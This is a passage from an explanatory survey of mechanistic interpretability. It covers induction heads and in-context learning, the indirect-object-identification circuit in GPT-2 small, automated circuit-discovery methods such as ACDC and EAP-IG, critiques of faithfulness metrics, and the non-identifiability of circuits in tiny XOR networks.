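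The score was roughly 0.4 for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger model predicted better at every position. The larger model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out. Because the score is so similar for these two models, it probably misses much of what people mean when they say that large models learn from context.

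### Smeared keys and ablations

If induction heads cause the change, making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. In an ordinary head, position $j$ offers a key $k_j$, computed from its own contents, for other positions to match against. In the "smeared key" version, each head $h$ mixes in the key from the position before:

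$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a number the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at position 3 in the example can now carry information about B without a previous-token head.

With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the shared timing, because the researchers changed the keys and observed the effect. It shows that access to the previous token's identity is enough to produce the ability in small models. However, smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, and Olsson and colleagues present results only for one- and two-layer models.

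Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For most other heads, ablation made the in-context learning score look better. They attribute this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more for copying to contribute. They did not run ablations on their large models. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

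| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP blocks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Later work has filled in part of the bottom row. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn synthetic token sequences from context. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Setting the heads' outputs to zero is a crude ablation, but the random controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. So induction heads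 matter in larger models, at least for tasks like this one, where the answer can be copied from the context.

### Few-shot tasks depend mostly on other heads

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which they give a model a few worked examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", and ask it to complete "wet:". Copying from the prompt can't supply the answer, "dry", because the word doesn't appear there.

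Other researchers had traced this ability to heads whose output encodes the task itself. One can extract that output, a function vector, and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, and the model will perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find them, they used a form of activation patching. They averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task, then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. The head's score is

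$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

the rise in the model's output for the correct answer $y$ when the average $\bar a$ replaces the head's own output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads for induction with the top 2% for function vectors. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Ablating the strongest induction heads will therefore tend to remove some function-vector ability as well.

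To separate the two kinds of head, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' token-loss measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models from 345 million parameters up, though the difference shrank as models grew. Both teams can be right because they measured different abilities, and it was a mistake to treat the token-loss score as a stand-in for few-shot learning.

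In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier been strong induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. This fits the order of events, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be the only route. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This fits less well with the damage from removing function-vector heads that do little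 induction. They leave to future work the direct test, which is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. As with the agreement heads in Pythia-1B, we know that one arrangement followed another but not whether the later one depended on the earlier one.

In-context learning can also fade as training goes on. In experiments from 2023, small transformers trained on a synthetic task first found the answers in the context, then later relied on associations stored in their weights, even as the training loss kept falling. Studying only the finished model may therefore reveal little about an ability it had earlier.

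### Why the change is abrupt

Several parts have to work together before induction improves performance, which may explain the sudden change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small transformers on synthetic data, intervening on their activations throughout training. The models developed several induction heads whose contributions added up, and performance jumped because of how three simpler subcircuits interacted.

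Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the mathematics for a toy version. Their model has two attention layers and an output layer. It reads $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. If the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can only ever move the weights within a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions grew large:

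- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item, which is the induction step.
- $\gamma$ makes the output layer read out the label found.

Training with the other 16 dimensions held at zero gave almost the same curves, and the head formed slightly sooner.

With some further simplifications, Muşat and colleagues proved that the three always grow in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, so reading it out helps a little, and $\gamma$ grows in a time proportional to $N$. The second layer can then start to learn, but the untrained first layer gives it little information about which item goes with which label. Its learning signal is proportional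 to $1/N^2$, so $\beta$ takes a time proportional to $N^2$. Once both have grown, the first layer gets a strong signal and $\alpha$ grows rapidly, so training finishes quickly after a long period in which little seems to happen. For large $N$, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the total time.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real models. The toy task rewards only induction, so attending to the previous token has no other use there. In ordinary text, knowing the previous token helps with many predictions.

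### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that works on natural text. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters with many combinations of batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and context size $C$ (tokens per sequence), and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They dated the formation of induction heads to the point where the prefix-matching score starts to climb. The number of updates needed was

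$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Model size made no significant difference. Multiplying the number of updates by $BC$, the number of tokens per update, converts it to tokens, and the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

The formula fits Olsson and colleagues' models less well. Their small models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and trained on about a million tokens per update. The formula predicts that induction heads would begin to form at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they formed at 1 to 3 billion. The context size lies outside the range Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula. Olsson and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could well have delayed the heads' formation.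 The constant 13.26 probably depends on training choices that the formula omits.

In Muşat and colleagues' toy model, induction heads form more slowly when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed in their runs, although they increased the total number of tokens. The difference may be that longer contexts in those runs bring more repetition as well as more distractors. In the toy model, the context holds only one useful pair however long it gets, so extra length only makes the search harder.

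Repetition affects whether induction heads form. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they never did. Aoyama and colleagues then generated artificial text in which they controlled the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is how often a token A turns up again after an earlier "A B", and reliability is how often B then follows it again. No heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency tested, but at a frequency of 0.1 they formed once reliability reached 0.3. In the fitted model, reliability counted for more than twice as much as frequency. Repetition alone was not enough. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head scored well on prefix matching, even at the highest rates of repetition.

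### Tracing the heads to training text

We can't determine from a dataset's properties which documents in an ordinary corpus cause induction heads to form. To study this, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would differ if one training sample had counted for slightly more.

The derivation starts from weights $\theta$ that minimise the average training loss. Giving a sample $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ shifts the minimum by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the slope of that sample's loss, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the average loss curves. Any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights then changes at the rate

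$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Chen, Luo and Pan let $f$ be a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, rather than the usual loss on a test example. They took the gradients and curvature over that head's weights only. Suppose the head has a single weight, and raising it by one unit would raise $f$ by 3. If the slope of the sample's loss is −2 and the curvature is 4, the influence is $-3 \times \tfrac14 \times (-2) = 1.5$. This is positive, so the sample strengthens the head.

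The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but a model a thousand steps into training is far from one. The calculation also approximates $H$, and because it is restricted to one head, it misses samples that help that head indirectly by improving the previous-token head. For these reasons, the scores are best treated as a ranking that needs to be tested by experiment.

For the test, they retrained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters on the original data in the original order. They scored every sample from the period when the heads form, about a million per model. In some runs they cancelled the updates from the top-ranked samples, up to about 10% of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of those samples. Cancelling the updates delayed or weakened the induction heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples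 had little effect.

The top samples were full of repetition: XML with repeated tags, LaTeX, code, database rows and even strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". This fits Aoyama and colleagues' result, since markup repeats often and reliably. The number of repeats doesn't fully explain the effect, however, because a control set matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and for other properties such as subject area, strengthened the heads less. Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10–16% over the ordinary runs by the end of the training interval.

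They call the most influential samples necessary and sufficient for the heads to develop. Their other results support a weaker claim, that these samples change how fast the heads form but ordinary text seems to be enough to form them eventually. Runs with deleted or repeated samples eventually converged to similar induction scores, and the score still rose when they masked 95% of the samples in the formation window. High-influence samples were also spread evenly through the data, and those from one stage of training worked about as well at another.

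The retrained models also complicate two earlier findings. All four sizes used the same batch and context sizes, so by Aoyama and colleagues' rule their induction heads should have formed at the same point in training. But the 14-million-parameter model changed between steps 1,200 and 2,000, while the window for the 160-million-parameter model ended before step 800. The smaller model is below the range Aoyama and colleagues tested, so the rule may fail for very small networks. In the 14-million-parameter model, the window for the previous-token head also closed at about step 1,200, before most of the rise in induction. This order is the reverse of the toy model's, as one might expect if attention to the previous token is useful for other reasons.

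### Do the samples work through the heads?

Chen, Luo and Pan then measured in-context learning in the retrained models. Repeating the top samples improved it as the induction heads strengthened, and deleting those samples made it worse. They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, though they accept that hidden confounders are possible.

The experiment shows that the samples affect both the heads and in-context learning, but not that they affect in-context learning through the heads, because the researchers manipulated only the data. Induction helps a model predict a long XML file, but so do simpler strategies, such as raising the probability of any tag that has already appeared or following the format of the lines above. Either would lower the loss late in a text without any prefix matching.

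Samples chosen for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on non-induction heads, so the samples aren't simply good for every head. But this comparison leaves out the MLP blocks, and a small effect spread over many components could still add up.

Their measure of in-context learning makes the problem worse. They subtract the average loss over roughly the first 50 tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at the 50th token alone. Olsson and colleagues chose that position because by then a model has inferred basics such as the language and the type of document. The newer score also includes those early gains, which markup-heavy training data could plausibly affect.

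One could add the same samples to the training of a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads and would take fairly little compute to train. If its in-context learning improved too, the samples would be helping by some means other than induction heads. In deeper models, one could block the induction heads' attention throughout training, much as the syntactic regulariser did with grammatical links in BERT, and measure how much of the benefit remains.

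Even a clear result would apply only to in-context learning as measured by token loss. For few-shot tasks, Chen, Luo and Pan cite earlier ablation work in which removing induction heads hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same effect at first, but in their larger models it almost disappeared once they left the function-vector heads out of the ablation.

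## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2

Induction heads also appear in larger circuits, where they sometimes do a different job. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that choice through 26 heads, including induction heads.

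They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The IOI circuit has since become the most studied circuit in any language model, and many arguments about what circuits prove have therefore been about it.

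### Seven groups of heads

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and saying the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads do roughly this. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the name that appears twice.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
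| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and mark the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
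| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Final "to" | Take over if the name movers stop working |

An induction head would normally promote "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, later heads use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they had the first two names swapped, so that "John" was still the repeated name but its first occurrence was in a different position, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity.

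### Path patching

To find these groups, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one route through the network. Ordinary patching lets every later component react to the changed head. Path patching blocks the routes that pass through other heads. Suppose the question is whether an early head directly affects the queries of the name movers:

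1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original again with the early head's output taken from the altered version. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record the queries the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the original a last time, replacing only those queries with the recorded ones, and measure the logit difference.

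The researchers first tested each head's direct route to the logits. Patching this route lowered the logit difference sharply for three heads, the name movers, and raised it for two others, the negative name movers. The researchers then tested routes into the name movers' queries, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and routes into those heads' values, which revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads.

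Each group then needed further tests to establish what its heads do. The evidence is strongest for the name movers. If a name mover attended fully to a name, that name would be among the five tokens the head promotes most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on attention patterns. They also left the MLP blocks untouched. Removing any single block after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how heads route names and leaves out part of the computation.

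### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name comes next but removes any information about which name was repeated. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference that the circuit $C$ then produces, and $F(M)$ is that of the full model $M$.

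Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's score is to the full model's. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's score. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only about 0.1, so a small gap evidently doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model break in the same way. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

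$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit omits, removing $K$ will cripple the circuit and leave the model working. The gaps were small when $K$ was a random set or a whole group of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst $K$ they could find, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

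The minimality criterion tests whether each head $v$ in the circuit $C$ is needed. For each $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, since some heads changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John", the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the comparison with "John" supports the explanation.

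### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary". The researchers selected the eight with the largest effects that belonged to no other group and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four varied more, and one had mainly copied the repeated name. The negative heads also suppressed "Mary" less, and head 10.7 began to promote it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

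The name movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads in the intact model, but ablation alone would have suggested that they hardly mattered. Ablation measures how well the model performs without a part, which may differ greatly from how much it normally relies on that part. Path patching to the logits avoids this problem by holding the other heads fixed so that they cannot compensate. But it would have missed most of the backup heads, because they have little direct effect until the name movers are ablated.

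Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this. Researchers have since reported backup routes in factual recall too.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output through the residual stream.

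ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each edge it replaces what the earlier node sends to the later one with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.) If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

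$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.01, the search deletes an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.204 and keeps one whose removal raises it from 0.204 to 0.250. The search is greedy, meaning it never restores a deleted edge, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On IOI, ACDC usually missed the negative name movers, because deleting a head that lowers the right answer's logit does little harm to the score. Conmy and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the choice of corrupted prompts.

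ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge, which is too slow for large models or many checkpoints. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Let $z_u$ be the output of an earlier node on the clean prompt, $z_u'$ its output on the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ the input to a later node, and $L$ the metric. To first order, corrupting the edge changes $L$ by

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

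Two forward passes give the outputs and one backward pass gives every gradient, however many edges there are.

The estimate fails when the metric's response curves or flattens out. Suppose a signal $x$ raises the logit difference one for one until $x = 1$ and has no further effect. If $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 1. But the slope at $x = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At $x = 0.5$, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, so multiplying their average of 1/3 by the change of −3 gives the correct effect, −1.

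In a real network, EAP-IG usually blends the embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients from those runs:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')},$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. This is still an approximation, because all the edges change together along the way.

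A fourth approach learns which parts to keep. Each component or edge gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes $m_i z_i + (1 - m_i) z_i'$, a blend of clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most masks towards 0. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, subnetwork probing, and found that it could sometimes fit the behaviour even in networks that had been reset to remove it. A good score from a learned mask could therefore partly reflect the optimisation.

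| Method | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | About one run per edge | Greedy choices that depend on order and threshold |
| EAP | Two forward passes, one backward | A slope at one point can misjudge a large change |
| EAP-IG | Several forward and backward passes | Still scores each edge separately, on blended inputs |
| Learned masks | A short training run | May find circuits the optimisation has created |

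Researchers compare such methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced with public leaderboards and a private test set. It scores circuits of many sizes and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method can't win by choosing one favourable threshold. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average in the benchmark's own comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements by later entrants, and says that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. The leaderboard measures how much behaviour a small circuit retains under one kind of ablation, so its rankings don't show whether that ablation is the right test.

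### Scores that change with the ablation

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit with small changes to the procedure. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically did better on the task than the full model.

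The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 500%, is 288%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own difference was close to zero. More worryingly, the scores for the middle half of the prompts were spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so 87% describes the average much better than it describes a typical prompt.

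Miller and colleagues also offer the best defence of circuits. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that work this out. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences supplies that information, so it tests only the choice between names. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things and give different results.

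Miller and colleagues checked this on tiny transformers compiled from programs, so that the true circuits were known. Conmy and colleagues had found that automated methods recovered these circuits only partly. But they had defined the true circuit by setting ablated values to zero, while their search replaced those values with ones from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods they tested recovered the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be meaningful if it is reported with the ablation and prompts that produced it. Differences in procedure don't explain why scores vary between sentences, because they still vary when the procedure is held fixed.

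### Sentences the circuit gets wrong

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They paired 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence from the full model. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached a maximum of 14.64. On "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the full model's top choice was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" when the sentence was paired with some of the corrupted ones.

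Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Gender could also explain the results, because in all ten pairs the right answer is typically a woman's name, while the corrupted sentence contains only names typical of men. If heads outside the circuit carry information about gender, the corrupted values would push the model away from the right name whatever the object was. Varying the object and the genders separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

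The million pairs were also a harsh test, because the corrupted sentences could differ in place and object as well as names. When the researchers kept the place and object the same, as earlier work had done, the average divergence fell to 0.59. The worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and on it the circuit strongly favored a wrong name. So the circuit describes the model's behavior fairly well on most sentences, but very badly on some ordinary ones.

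The circuit for completing years held up much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. But Makou and colleagues cite these adversarial results, along with formal tests by Shi and co-authors (2024), as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

### The same head with different inputs

The scores may be uneven partly because the model doesn't handle every sentence the same way. In half the templates the right answer comes first ("Mary and John", then "John gave"), and in the other half it comes second ("John and Mary", then "John gave"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher when the answer came second.

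Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence. Their method starts with a head that attends from one token to another. It splits the residual stream at those tokens into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond. It removes the most important pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces form the links of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from.

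The circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly into two clusters by the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M split into many smaller clusters by the wording of the template. Many of the same heads appeared in both GPT-2 small clusters, but name mover 9.9 received markedly different signals in each. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads added a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 9.9 matched this with a similar signal at "to". When the right name came first, that signal did not help, and the head used more general cues about repetition and structure.

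A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed a statistical test of whether they fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, but they assume that two circuits with different links are different circuits. Whether several circuits can explain one task equally well is a separate problem.

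*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which used sparse autoencoders to trace features, gives the original account some support. The features that moved names came from heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the induction features came from heads 5.5 and 6.9, all of which Wang and colleagues had identified. The previous-token features matched less closely, coming from head 2.2 but also from head 3.2, which is not in the original circuit. This study, too, found subtle differences between the two name orders. The list of heads has therefore largely held up across quite different methods, but the idea that they carry out one uniform procedure has not.

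### The circuit over training

All these studies examined finished models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit across 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

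The smallest model never learned the task. In the others, name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as performance improved or just before. Larger models did not always learn faster. Those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned soonest, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which Tigges and colleagues tested only for behaviour, learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

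The heads then kept changing. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over similar roles, and performance stayed roughly level. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may partly explain this, but they did not test it. The model's successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11"), changed similarly. The main one, head 5.9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it.

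Tigges and colleagues tested whether the procedure had changed along with the heads. At every checkpoint they tested, they identified the heads in each role again and used path patching to measure how much of each step those heads accounted for. For example, if the effects of all earlier heads on the name movers add up to 1.6 in logit difference, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2, the score for that step is 75%. They calculated one score for the heads that write the answer, one for the S-inhibition heads that guide the name movers, and one for the induction and duplicate-token heads that feed into the S-inhibition heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, with the final step above 70%, and did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

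This is good evidence that the broad division of labour lasts longer than the heads that carry it out, but the details vary between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though the larger models did. Pythia also had heads that lower the logits of repeated words, like GPT-2's negative name movers, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong name. The scores are averages over 70 sentences, so they would not show a change in how the model handles one kind of wording, and Franco and colleagues' circuits for Pythia-160M do differ by wording.

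The claim that a particular head moves names therefore applies to one set of weights, and has been tested on certain prompts using a particular ablation method. Anyone monitoring the mechanism in Pythia-160M through head 4.6 would have lost track of it a tenth of the way through training, without seeing a marked drop in performance. It is safer to claim that the model has name movers, and to find them again by experiment whenever the weights change.

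## Different circuits for one copying task

Different attention heads did the same job at different points in Pythia-160M's training. A finished model may also contain several sets of parts that could each do the job. If so, a circuit that passes every test may be only one of many that would pass.

The differences between these circuits are harmless if the circuits describe one computation in different terms, or list different connections that carry the same signal. But if the circuits imply different computations, researchers relying on them would make conflicting predictions about new inputs or about edits to the model.

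### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. To find out whether explanations of networks are identifiable, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

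They tested every subset of the neurons and connections, with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by choosing a threshold for every neuron, so that its activation counts as 0 or 1, and naming the resulting logic gate. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows where the readings come from. Both of its first-layer neurons have their highest activation when neither input is 1, a lower one when exactly one is, and the lowest when both are. If activations above a threshold count as true, a neuron computes "not both" when the threshold is between the lower two levels and "neither" when it is between the upper two. The network can compute XOR from these two values, since exactly one input is 1 when "not both" is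 true and "neither" is false. One reading labels the first neuron "not both" and the second "neither", another reverses the labels, and both fit. Each neuron's activation tracks how many inputs are 1, and the readings conflict only because they reduce this graded signal to two values.

Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a later neuron that computes "not both, or neither" always gives the same value as one that computes "not both". Many of the circuit's 24 readings differ in ways like these.

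Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that match its steps. One algorithm checks for "at least one, and not both". On the input (1, 1), it outputs 0 because "not both" is false. If a neuron represents "not both", copying in its activation from a run on (0, 0), where "not both" is true, should change the output to 1. An algorithm passes if every such swap has the predicted effect.

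In the second network, four of 56 candidate algorithms passed. They form two pairs, each differing only in which value is labelled 0 and which 1. For instance, "at least one, and not both" is the same procedure as "not (both or neither)", and the two fitted the same neurons. The counts therefore overstate the number of different computations, though the 85 circuits still contain different parts.

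Widening both hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, lowered the median. Language models have far more parts than these toy networks but also far more to learn, so we can't tell from these results whether language models have the same problem.

### 75 circuits for copying

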